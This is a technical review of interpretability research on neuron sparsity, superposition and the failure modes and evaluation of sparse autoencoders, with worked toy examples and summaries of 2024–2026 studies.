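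The study also qualifies the original figure of 7.8%. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that is active on every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it intact. Counting its neurons raises the share kept to about 18%. If all the active neurons are ranked together instead, the model needs about 12% of them. By either measure, the model can still do without most of its active neurons on any one token.

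### The dispute over superposition

If neurons are this easy to describe, networks may not pack unrelated features together the way the superposition hypothesis predicts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known examples attributed to it, including some that Cammarata had helped discover.

Many of those examples came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained it with more modern architectural features but the same size and training data. In the retrained network, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also mostly easy to interpret.

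Cammarata's smaller networks are the most informative. The superposition hypothesis predicts that a network with too few neurons will start to combine unrelated features. In these networks, the neurons instead became more general, so that one neuron covered all kinds of cars where a larger network had several for particular kinds. If this is typical, a small network inherits the world's variables in less detail.

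Cammarata also reinterprets some of the old evidence. A well-known circuit seemed to store a car feature across several dog neurons for later neurons to recover, but no later neuron uses that combination. A neuron that responded to both cats and cars turned out to detect a V shape they share, as Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports.

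For language models, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job and about another 7% have two related jobs. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that can be positive or negative has two. Jobs that seem unrelated often develop by gradual extension, as when a neuron that detects the letters "iy" comes to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". One could construct such an explanation for almost any pair of jobs after the fact, but Cammarata also followed neurons during training and saw them develop this way. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations we count and on what we treat as one job.

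Cammarata's essay had a mixed reception. Newsroom America reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the workings of the best models. Hilton's point is compatible with much of Cammarata's, because someone could know what most neurons respond to without knowing how they combine to produce an answer.

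*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) provides more systematic evidence by examining what neurons contribute to the output. When a neuron fires, it adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer. If a neuron had two unrelated jobs, that vector would normally have to contain both results, so doing either job would add the other's result as noise. Shone and Dunlap found two unrelated concepts in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for two unrelated inputs, a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it contributes "John" both times.

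This is probably the best evidence against superposition among neurons, though it depends on whether the tool used to read the output vectors can detect a second concept. They also found that facts are usually spread over many neurons, most of which represent related concepts. In the sequel, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

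A neuron can also seem to respond to unrelated things because the observer lacks the right concept. A commenter on the post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* imagines a neuron that responds both to warmer gases and to two gases mixing. Both involve higher entropy, but an observer who had never heard of entropy would conclude that they were unrelated.

The case against superposition is also stronger for neurons than for the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects compression in the residual stream, where it is much more needed, but thinks that compression in the neurons too would cause too much interference. On this view, SAEs may still be useful for the residual stream, but an SAE with many more latents than the MLP layer has neurons would have no superposition to undo there, and its sparsity penalty would split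 units that were already usable.

Other researchers still regard superposition as the main obstacle. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, suggest that features are packed so tightly into the residual stream that many connections between them are accidental and either useless or harmful. They hope to identify these "interference weights" and remove them to recover a sparse model. This would explain how a network with dense weights could compute sparsely. The idea also makes the claim of sparsity harder to refute, because dense connections count against it only if we can show that removing the weak or unhelpful ones damages the model.

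### Where the sparsity comes from

Even if a small share of a trained network's neurons does most of its computation, none of these measurements shows that this sparsity comes from the world, and several suggest other sources.

Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 is the clearest case. Changing the architecture but not the training images took the last layer from almost no interpretable neurons to nearly all. Interpretable neurons are not the same as sparse computation, but if interpretability can change this much while the data stay fixed, it can't be a simple copy of the data's structure.

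In mixture-of-experts models, for example, a router decides which experts process each token, and it can make neurons look selective by sending them only similar tokens. inneratom-ai tested this in two models by grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective as before, which means that much of their apparent specialisation came from the grouping. The study did not run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being processed.

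The comparison with random networks in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* shows that training matters, if we set aside the problem of scale. But training combines the data with an objective, an optimiser and an architecture, and resetting the weights removes all their effects at once.

The choice of test data may also matter. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether the results of Tigges and colleagues would hold for gibberish, or for random patterns that a model must learn from the prompt. If the same small share of neurons were enough for strings of random words, the sparsity would be hard to attribute to the structure of ordinary text. Needing many more neurons would suggest that the structure of the input plays a part.

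A more direct test would vary how many direct causes each variable in the data has, while keeping the architecture and training method fixed. The experiments with five hidden processes come closest, because the researchers generated the data themselves. But those processes were independent, so the causal structure behind the data was already sparse. The networks' tendency to represent the processes separately, even with spare capacity, may come from the transformer architecture and might persist if every process depended on all the others.

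## What the methods return when the data are less sparse than assumed

When the data are less sparse than an SAE's loss assumes, training still produces a dictionary, often one with low reconstruction error and latents that people can name. None of this reveals the mismatch, so researchers have studied the resulting errors mainly by training SAEs on artificial data with known features and by working out which solutions give a low loss.

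### Too few active latents, or too many

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) argues that the data have a correct L0, and that an SAE with a different L0 learns the wrong directions. Most researchers instead treat L0 as a free choice, where a lower value gives simpler explanations and somewhat worse reconstruction.

When some inputs contain more features than the number of latents an SAE may use, the wrong dictionary can give a lower training error than the correct one. In a small example, two features have orthogonal directions f₁ and f₂ of length one, and each has strength 1 when present. Each occurs alone on 15% of inputs, they occur together on 10%, and the remaining 60% have neither. The SAE has two latents but may use only one per input. If its latents match the features, it reconstructs every input perfectly except those with both features, where it misses one of them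 completely. The average squared error, which training minimizes, is 0.10. Tilting the first latent towards the second feature, to (2f₁ + f₂)/√5, raises the error on inputs with f₁ alone from 0 to 0.2 but lowers the error on inputs with both from 1 to 0.2. The average falls to 0.05, half that of the correct dictionary.

Tilting by a small angle t reduces the error by about 2t on each input with both features and increases it by only about t² on each input with f₁ alone, so even a tiny tilt lowers the total error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a general version of this result for a simplified TopK SAE and any number of orthogonal features. If some inputs contain more than k features, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error, so training will move away from it.

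In a toy model with five features and a true L0 of 2, the first feature was positively correlated with the other four. With L0 set to 2, the SAE learned all five features exactly. With L0 set to 1.8, the latents for the other four features each took on a component of the first feature, even though training started from the correct solution. When the correlation was negative, they took on a negative component instead. In a language model, the latent for French poetry might similarly contain a small negative component of the Harry Potter feature.

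When features were uncorrelated, the latents didn't mix, although the theorem says they should mix even if features only sometimes occur together. This is probably because the theorem's SAE has no offsets. The offsets in a trained SAE can make up for a missing feature's average contribution, as long as that average doesn't depend on which other features are present.

A larger toy model had 50 correlated features in 100 dimensions, with a true L0 of 11. An SAE with an L0 of 11 again recovered the features. At an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct but others were not. At an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features, and the trained SAE's squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the correct dictionary and the same L0 limit.

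That comparison undermines a standard way of judging SAEs. Researchers usually compare designs by reconstruction error at the same L0, as Bussmann and colleagues did when they found that BatchTopK beat TopK. If the chosen L0 is too low, the design that mixes features more effectively may score better.

To fix this, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a way to look for the right L0 without knowing the features. Latents become more similar in direction when they each absorb part of the same feature. For example, two otherwise orthogonal latents that each have a component of 0.3 along a shared feature have a cosine similarity of 0.09. In the toy models, the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of latents was lowest at the true L0.

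They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on two small language models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, and tested how well a few latents could predict labels in more than 100 classification tasks. In both models the best scores came at an L0 of about 200, just above the point where the similarity between latents rose sharply. Most of the open SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100.

This is good evidence that many SAEs are too sparse to be useful for classification, but weaker evidence that 200 is the true number of features on a token. For one layer of Gemma, the similarity measure was nearly flat over a wide range of L0, so it could rule out very low values but not identify the best one. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to fire too often and others too rarely, which suggests that no single cut-off suits them all. JumpReLU SAEs, which have a separate threshold for each latent, did better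 than BatchTopK SAEs at high L0. In the toy model, they also settled near the true L0 for a wide range of penalty strengths.

If the right L0 is uncertain, it seems safer to guess high. On the 50-feature model, the SAE still found the features when L0 started at 20 and was lowered to 11 during training, but many latents stayed wrong when it started at 2 and was raised to 11.

### When one feature implies another

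Even with the right L0, the latents may not match the true features when one feature never occurs without another. For example, suppose a general feature, "starts with S", and a specific one, "the word *short*", have orthogonal unit directions g and s. Both are present on the token "short", so the activation vector is g + s. Separate latents for g and s reconstruct it with activations of 1 and 1, for an L1 penalty of 2λ. A single latent in the direction (g + s)/√2 reconstructs it equally well with an activation of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ.

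An SAE with two latents for these words therefore does best with g and the merged direction. The first latent fires on "sun" and "silver" but not on "short". Anyone labeling it from the words it fires on would call it "starts with S" and overlook exceptions like "short". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found this in SAEs trained on language models. In *A is for Absorption*, they call it feature absorption, because the specific latent has absorbed part of the general latent's function. A safety monitor built on such a latent could miss cases in the same way, and a list of the latent's strongest activations would not reveal them.

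Absorption can occur even when an input has few active features. The token "short" has only two in this example, and both may be rare, but they violate the assumption that features are independent.

When the specific feature occurs without the general one, the merged latent reconstructs it poorly, with a squared error of about a half. With λ = 0.1, the merged latent still gives a lower loss than a separate one if this happens in fewer than about 11% of the specific feature's appearances. With λ = 0.2, the limit is about 20%. Absorption also occurred with imperfect co-occurrence in the toy experiments in *toy models of feature absorption in saes*, depending on the strength of the penalty.

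Those experiments also produced partial absorption when the features varied in strength. For example, on a token where the general feature has strength 1.5 and the specific one has strength 1, the merged latent accounts for one unit of each, so the general latent fires at 0.5 instead of 1.5. A researcher might mistake this weak activation for noise.

One repair is to tie the encoder to the decoder, so that each latent responds to the same direction it adds to the reconstruction. The general latent can stay inactive on "short" only by subtracting s from its reading of g, which a tied encoder can't do. Tying therefore prevents absorption in the toy models. But it also stops a latent from subtracting interference from overlapping directions, so it may do more harm in a real network, where features are probably not orthogonal.

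Feature splitting is closely related. Bricken and colleagues found a single latent for base64 (a way of writing data as text) in a small dictionary. In larger dictionaries, it was replaced by separate latents for base64's digits, its letters and its encoded ASCII text. The SAE's loss is enough to explain why the general latent disappeared, so its absence does not show that the network has no general concept of base64.

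### What every optimal dictionary has in common

William Dorrell shows why in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*. The paper derives conditions that any dictionary minimising the L1 loss must satisfy, assuming that the encoder can always find the best activations. It makes no assumption about how the data arose.

One necessary condition for a pair of latents limits the angle between their directions. The second latent's activation is shifted to have a mean of zero, then rescaled so that its lowest value is −1. The negative of the cosine of the angle must lie within the range of these rescaled values on inputs where the first latent is off.

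Suppose "labrador" has an activation of 1 on 20% of inputs and 0 on the rest, so its rescaled values are 4 and −1. Because all labradors are dogs, "labrador" is always at −1 while "dog" is off. The cosine must then be exactly 1, so the two latents must have the same direction. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain separate latents for "dog" and "labrador" if "labrador" fires only when "dog" does. If the two were independent, "labrador" would take both values while "dog" was off, and the range from −1 to 4 would allow any angle.

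Splitting and absorption both get around the condition by making the latents mutually exclusive. Splitting does this with a latent for each breed, and absorption does it with a "dog" latent that does not activate on labradors. Absorption is then a form of splitting in which one category is "every dog without a latent of its own".

The problem remains even if the dictionary has no latent for "labrador". Dorrell derives a similar condition for whatever the dictionary doesn't reconstruct. If "dog" has a latent and "labrador" doesn't, tilting the "dog" latent towards the labrador direction lowers the loss, even if the network's directions for the two are orthogonal.

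In an SAE trained on GPT-2 small, none of about 14 million pairs of latents broke the pairwise condition on text like its training data. The SAE evidently came close to an optimum, at least in this respect. But the absence of nested latents is no evidence about GPT-2, since the loss would have removed them whatever the network represented. Nested pairs did appear when Dorrell applied the same SAE to French and German text and to computer code. In French, for example, a latent for French loan words was active whenever a latent for "as" or "like" was.

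Dorrell also asks whether larger dictionaries ever stop splitting. If an input uses two latents with different directions, a single latent pointing straight at that input would reconstruct it with less total activation, as in the earlier example where the total fell from 2 to 1.41. With no limit on dictionary size, splitting stops only when every ray of data from the SAE's constant offset has its own latent. (Inputs within λ/2 of the offset don't need one, because the penalty would set its activation to zero.) If the data lie on four rays, four latents are enough. In a language model, hardly any two activation vectors will lie on exactly the same ray, so splitting could go on for as long as the dictionary keeps growing.

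The theory covers the ideal L1 problem, not actual SAE encoders. Its conditions are necessary but not sufficient for a dictionary to be correct.

### Features that need more than one direction

The features discussed so far each have a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need several. They call a feature reducible if some rotation splits it into parts that are independent or never occur together. For example, the latitude and longitude of a place could be independent, and breeds of dog never occur together. A circle is not reducible, because knowing a point's horizontal position narrows down its vertical position, and both are nonzero at most points.

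Researchers found days of the week and months of the year arranged in order around circles in the activations of the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Each circle appeared in a group of SAE latents, not in a single latent. They found the circles by grouping latents with similar directions and then rebuilding the activations from one group at a time.

The penalty explains why a circle takes so many latents. If the seven days of the week are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1, four latents pointing up, down, left and right can rebuild all seven days with an average total activation of 1.27. Seven latents, one for each day, need a total activation of only 1, so the loss is lower with seven if the dictionary has room for them. The list of latents is then Monday, Tuesday and so on, which doesn't show that Monday follows Sunday.

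In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied this for curved shapes in general, which they call manifolds. They distinguish three outcomes. In *capture*, a small fixed group of latents is active everywhere on the shape, and their activations vary smoothly along it. In *shattering*, each latent covers its own stretch of the shape. In *dilution*, many overlapping and partly redundant latents together cover the shape.

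They built artificial data from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, and trained TopK SAEs on sums of a few shapes at a time. The SAEs captured the shapes best when k was near 4. Smaller values shattered the shapes, and larger values diluted them. This agrees with the results on incorrectly set L0, even though the features here are not single directions.

In Llama-3.1-8B, five kinds of SAE all showed dilution. Adding latents kept improving the reconstruction of a shape well after they outnumbered the dimensions the shape occupied. In the representation of calendar years, most SAEs had some latents that responded to a particular last digit, and so fired on one year in ten, and others that carried information about the decade. Someone looking at only one of these latents would have trouble guessing that it was part of a timeline.

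Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this explains some familiar complaints about SAEs. Two training runs may learn different latents because they divided the same curve at different points. Strengthening one latent may fail to steer a model because it pushes the activations off the curve.

Their proposed repair is to regroup the latents after training. Let sᵢ be 1 if latent i is active on an input and −1 if it isn't, and fit the probability of each pattern with an Ising model, borrowed from the physics of magnets:

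p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The hᵢ account for how often each latent fires, and Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between two latents, controlling for the others. The link is positive between latents that capture a shape together and negative between latents that divide it between them. Grouping latents by these links recovered shapes for temperature, colour and political bias, and also found an unexpected one for measurement error in scientific writing.

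Engels and colleagues had used similarity of direction, but it separated the known shapes poorly. This is understandable because Monday and Thursday point in nearly opposite directions on the same circle. Bhalla and colleagues describe their method as a workaround, since latents that respond to more than one shape make the links less clear.

Dividing a circle into pieces may sometimes be right. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether a model uses the points between the days on the weekday circle. They moved an early-layer activation of Llama-3.1-8B steadily around the circle and measured the effect on later layers and on the output. The effect changed little near each day and rapidly in between. When prompts expressed uncertainty between two days, the activations didn't land between them, but mostly stayed in line with one of the two and moved towards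 the centre of the circle.

In ordinary text, activations for the same day of the week were widely scattered, and many seemed to fall between days. To check whether they did, Gupta and colleagues swapped the other six days into each passage and subtracted the average of the seven activations from each. This removed the shift that the surrounding text had caused in all seven days, which reduced the scatter from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius and left seven clusters.

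If this is right, seven weekday latents describe the model's states quite well but leave out the order of the days. That matters only if the model uses the order. Engels and colleagues intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and concluded that the models use them to work out, for example, which day is two days after Monday. Gupta and colleagues cite later work by Feucht and colleagues in which a model had such a circle but didn't calculate with it. Gupta and colleagues' own result may not carry over to colours or temperatures, because days are discrete. They also found that the weekday words in the model's output cause a large part of the step pattern, though not all of it.

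### Signals present on much of the text

Some SAE latents are active on 10% to 50% of all tokens. Since SAEs are supposed to be sparse, many researchers suspected that these dense latents were by-products of training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this on Gemma 2 2B in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from the activations, and a new SAE trained on what was left had far fewer dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, the new SAE had about as many dense latents as the original. The density therefore comes from particular directions in the activations and isn't created by training alone.

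Dense latents mostly come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. This is because latents can't be negative, so a quantity that is sometimes above its usual level and sometimes below it needs one latent for each side.

Dorrell's theory accounts for the details. Suppose the data vary along a single line and the SAE reconstructs them almost perfectly. The SAE's total activation is then the average distance between the data and its constant offset. This distance is smallest when the offset is the median of the data. Half of the inputs lie on each side of the median, so the best SAE has two latents, and neither is active more than 50% of the time. If more than half of the inputs share the lowest value, that value is the median and one latent is enough. Sun and colleagues observed the same upper limit of 50%.

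Likewise, if the six quantities in the kitchen from the first section rose and fell in exact proportion, the activations would lie on a line. The best SAE would then have two latents, roughly "higher than the median kitchen" and "lower than the median kitchen", neither of which is one of the six variables.

Sun and colleagues worked out what many of the dense latents represent:

- *Position*. Some track how far a token is from the start of its sentence, paragraph or text.
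- *Spelling*. Some raise or lower the scores of next tokens that begin with a given letter. One was active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affected most began with R.
- *Confidence*. At least one pair affects how spread out the model's predictions are, while having little direct effect on which token comes next.
- *Current topic*. Some pairs appear to distinguish whichever two ideas matter in the present text, such as facts about a casino and the search for a buyer.

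Position and confidence are relevant to every prediction, so representing them all the time is useful to a network. They are counterexamples to the claim that features are rarely active.

When Sun and colleagues strengthened one topic latent in such a pair, the model's text often moved towards the idea that the latent had marked in that passage. They then asked a language model to match the new text with examples of the two latents. The match was unclear at most 5% of the time with examples from the same passage, but 53% to 80% of the time with examples from other passages. The latents may stand for something abstract that is hard to describe, or their meaning may change from text to text, in which case no fixed label would be correct.

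Allowing latents to be negative removes the opposite pairs but doesn't make the signals sparse, so the penalty still applies to them on a large share of tokens.

### Concepts that persist

On the tenth page of a court report, the judge, the defendant and the charge are still relevant, even if a given sentence mentions none of them. Lubana and colleagues found that activations occupy more dimensions later in a text, which an SAE's fixed prior doesn't allow for.

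Suppose the activations near some point vary in m independent directions, and an SAE that may use at most m latents still reconstructs them accurately. They prove that the SAE must then use different sets of latents for some pair of nearby activations. Because of this mismatch, a smooth change in the network looks like a sudden one in the SAE. An earlier version of the work also reports that SAEs recover concepts less well, and reconstruct activations less accurately, later in a text.

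Lubana and colleagues propose Temporal Feature Analysis, which splits each activation vector into two parts. An attention mechanism predicts the first part from the preceding tokens, and an ordinary sparse code describes the rest. The sparsity penalty applies only to the second part. On Gemma-2-2B, the method reconstructed activations about as well as the best standard SAEs.

The two parts contained different information. The researchers divided the activations into slow and fast components and measured how closely each code matched them, on a scale from 0 to 1. The predicted part scored 0.75 on the slow component, compared with 0.35 to 0.37 for standard SAEs, which scored 0.54 on the fast component. In stories, the predicted part was similar for tokens within the same event and changed when a new event began, whereas SAE codes mostly grouped tokens by the word itself.

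Another test used sentences such as "The old man the boat". Readers first take "the old man" as a phrase, then have to go back because "man" is the verb. The SAE codes grouped the words according to the misleading reading, while the predicted part followed the correct one.

The method was designed to separate slow from fast information, so its success at this is unsurprising. The results on garden-path sentences are more persuasive because the training objective includes no grammatical term. But the method achieves them by dropping the sparse code for information that persists. It also still assumes that the novel parts of successive tokens are independent, which Lubana and colleagues acknowledge may be false.

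### Good reconstruction without causal effect

An SAE latent may describe a pattern in the activations that the network doesn't use. This could happen even with perfectly sparse data, but the errors above make it more likely, because they add directions that help reconstruction and don't belong to any single feature.

The weekday circle contains a clear example of a pattern that has almost no effect on the model's output. Engels and colleagues noticed that "early" and "late" shift a day slightly towards its neighbours, which suggested that the circle also records the time of day. Gupta and colleagues confirmed the shift and measured it at no more than 6.3 degrees for clock times, but found that phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. They then asked the model to complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next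 or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it by the same amount in another direction, outside the circle, made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. A description based on the circle alone would have been wrong about where the model represents the time of day.

Dense latents that affect the model's confidence are hard to interpret from the tokens on which they fire, so researchers could easily dismiss them as noise. Sun and colleagues identified the latents' role by removing their directions and measuring how the spread of the model's predictions changed. The change was much smaller when they froze the normalisation step, which rescales the activations, so the latents probably affect confidence through that step.

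If L0 is too low, latents mix features, so strengthening one latent strengthens parts of several features at once, possibly in combinations that never occur, such as a token that means both dog and fish. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that this is one reason steering with SAEs has had disappointing results. The mixing would also make a causal test misleading, because if the intervention had a large effect, a researcher would credit it to the single concept on the latent's label.

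### Which errors a better penalty can repair

Some of these errors come from details of the loss. A better value of L0, or a separate threshold for each latent, reduces the mixing of correlated features. Allowing negative activations removes the opposite pairs. Penalising only what is new at each token avoids penalising persistent concepts repeatedly. These changes all keep a sparsity prior and make it fit the data better, but each needs information about the data that a researcher may not have.

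Absorption, splitting and the division of curves are harder to repair, because they reduce almost any measure of how much of the dictionary is in use. Suppose two features with orthogonal directions occur together, each at strength 1. With λ set to 1, we can compare the loss for two separate latents with the loss for one merged latent under different penalties.

| Penalty | Two separate latents | One merged latent |
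|---|---|---|
| Total activation (L1) | 2 | 1.41 |
| Number of active latents | 2 | 1 |
| Length of the pair, √(z₁² + z₂²) | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Counting latents instead of summing their activations strengthens the incentive to merge. A fixed k doesn't remove it either, because merging two latents makes room for another that can reduce the error. Only the last penalty, which treats the two latents as one group, is the same whether or not they are merged. It would also be the same for every point on the weekday circle, so there would be no gain from dividing the circle into seven.

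But a group penalty works by dropping the sparsity requirement within each group. Someone has to decide which latents belong together, and "dog" would have to share a group with every breed. Sparsity was also meant to identify the network's own directions, but a group penalty can't do this within a group because it is the same for any rotation of the directions there.

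## Tests that separate sparsity found from sparsity imposed

A TopK SAE returns a sparse description whether the activations come from a language model or a random number generator. A low L0 is therefore no evidence about the activations if the researcher chose it in advance. Readable latents are weak evidence unless we know that an SAE trained on activations without sparse structure would produce less readable ones.

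Researchers can test how much of a result comes from the method by repeating the analysis where the structure is missing. They can fix part of the SAE at random values, randomise the network's weights, or replace the activations with noise. They can also plant features of their own and check whether the method finds them.

### Planted features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built synthetic data from 3,200 features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space. Each input was a sum of about 20 features at varying strengths. Every SAE had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so its settings matched the data, which nobody can ensure for a real network.

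In one version, all the features were equally common. Three of the four SAE designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, which nests small dictionaries inside larger ones) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200. The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9%. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to its hard limit on the number of active latents for each input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions.

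In a more realistic version, the most common features occurred on about 6% of inputs and the rarest occurred on about three in a million. All four designs explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

The 7–9% figure sounds worse than it is. If those features are exactly the most common ones, they account for 50–59% of all feature occurrences, and TopK's 43% would account for nearly 99%. The task is also hard, since the compressed sensing bound from an earlier section requires about 323 dimensions to guarantee recovery of 20 active features out of 3,200, and these data had 100. But TopK's success with equally common features shows that an SAE can learn the directions anyway, so the other three designs did fail in that case.

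Their answers were as sparse as the ground truth but still wrong, and explained variance did little to reveal the error. The data contained no noise, so the true features at the right strengths would have explained all of the variance. With a real network we don't know how much variance can be explained, so 71% might look acceptable.

### Frozen SAEs

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three handicapped versions:

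- *Frozen decoder*: the latents' directions stay at random values, and only the encoder and offsets learn.
- *Soft-frozen decoder*: each direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- *Frozen encoder*: what each latent responds to stays random, apart from its threshold, and the directions learn.

The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, trained on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. Probing accuracy measures how well the single most relevant latent predicts a label such as a person's profession. Guessing would score 0.5. The editing score is high if swapping latents between "Paris" and "Tokyo" changes the country in the model's answer without changing other attributes, such as the language.

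| SAE | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The fully trained SAE scored 0.90 for interpretability and the best frozen SAE scored about 0.87, on the kind of description test that Tigges and colleagues used on neurons.

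Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the frozen versions match trained SAEs, but their main comparison uses the best frozen version for each score, and no single version comes close to the trained SAEs on all of them. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, the trained SAEs were significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on probing in 21 of 30 and on editing in 20 of 30. Each comparison used only three training runs, so the lack of a significant difference in the others doesn't show that the scores are equal.

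The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it seems. In the 2,304 dimensions of this layer, a random starting direction r is almost at right angles to any particular feature f. A latent can move to 0.8r + 0.6f within the limit, giving it a cosine similarity of 0.6 with f, and its encoder can respond to f alone. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any latent being able to reach an arbitrary feature is below 1 in 10^300, but that is for an exact match. Their tests with a stricter limit are more persuasive, because when the limit is 0.95, a latent's cosine similarity with f can reach only about 0.31, and the editing score was still 0.68.

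The frozen encoder is probably the best of the three tests for interpretability and probing. Both measures depend on when latents fire, which the other two versions can still learn. About 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability, where guessing would score 0.5. In probing, it kept about 60% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by chance.

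They acknowledge that their planted features occurred independently, unlike those of real networks, although TopK also came closest to the true directions in a further test with correlated features. They also note that they did not test related tools such as transcoders, which imitate a layer's computation instead of rebuilding its activations. They don't claim to know why the frozen versions do so well, and they present the results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict against SAEs.

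A benchmark can rank SAEs correctly and still give high scores to SAEs that recover the true features imperfectly. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) complements the frozen baselines by auditing benchmarks with 35 SAEs and 16,384 planted features, many of them arranged in hierarchies. Probing accuracy rose with true recovery, with rank correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 for concepts the SAEs had room to represent. But when the probe could use 16 latents, nearly every SAE scored above 0.99 on single features, although the average cosine similarity between latents and their matching features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Another common score, which measures how well removing latents corrects a biased classifier, ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, and Chanin advises against using it.

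### Untrained networks

Freezing the SAE leaves the language model intact, so even a random latent responds to activations shaped by training. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Some copies had the weights from before training, and others had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. As a control, they gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, so repeats of a word no longer gave the model the same input.

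In the largest model, the interpretability scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored near chance. Reconstruction measures were also generally closer between the trained and random networks than between either and the control. In the smallest models, the random networks scored lower than the trained ones. Bricken and colleagues had also found that such scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one.

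At every depth of the random networks, most latents fired on only one or a few tokens. In the trained networks, latents in later layers fired on a wider variety of tokens, as we would expect if they represented more abstract properties. An average interpretability score does not reflect this difference, because single-token latents can also score well when a description such as "fires on the word *Tuesday*" is easy to check.

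Heap and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is that the text is already sparse and a random network passes this on. Suppose an input is x = Dz + noise, where z lists the strengths of a few active features and D holds their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

The directions change from D to WD, but z stays the same, so the output is exactly as sparse as the input. In text, each position holds exactly one token from a vocabulary of about 50,000, so token identity is about as sparse as a variable can be.

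The other explanation is that random networks create apparent sparsity. Heap and colleagues passed sparse artificial data and Gaussian noise through a small untrained ReLU network. An SAE needed far fewer active latents for the sparse data than for the noise before they passed through the network, but the difference was small afterwards. This suggests that the network made even the noise look fairly sparse. Pre-trained word vectors also became easier to describe sparsely after passing through such a network. Heap and colleagues leave open which explanation matters more for transformers.

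If the sparsity comes from the text, link 1 in the defence of the penalty is true in the occurrence sense, at least for tokens, even if the network has learned nothing. If it comes from the architecture, a sparse description is evidence about neither the world nor what the network learned.

### Repeating the training

Comparing SAEs across training runs does separate trained networks from random ones. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random starting values. They called a latent stable if a similar direction appeared in at least 95% of the other runs. About 52% of latents were stable, and about 10% appeared in almost none of the other runs. For a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable share collapsed, although many of the latents still had high interpretability scores.

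A latent can be stable across training runs and still be incorrect. When the wrong dictionary has the lowest loss, as with feature absorption, every run may learn the same incorrect latents. The most stable SAEs in the study had an L1 penalty, but they reconstructed the activations less well than TopK SAEs of similar sparsity.

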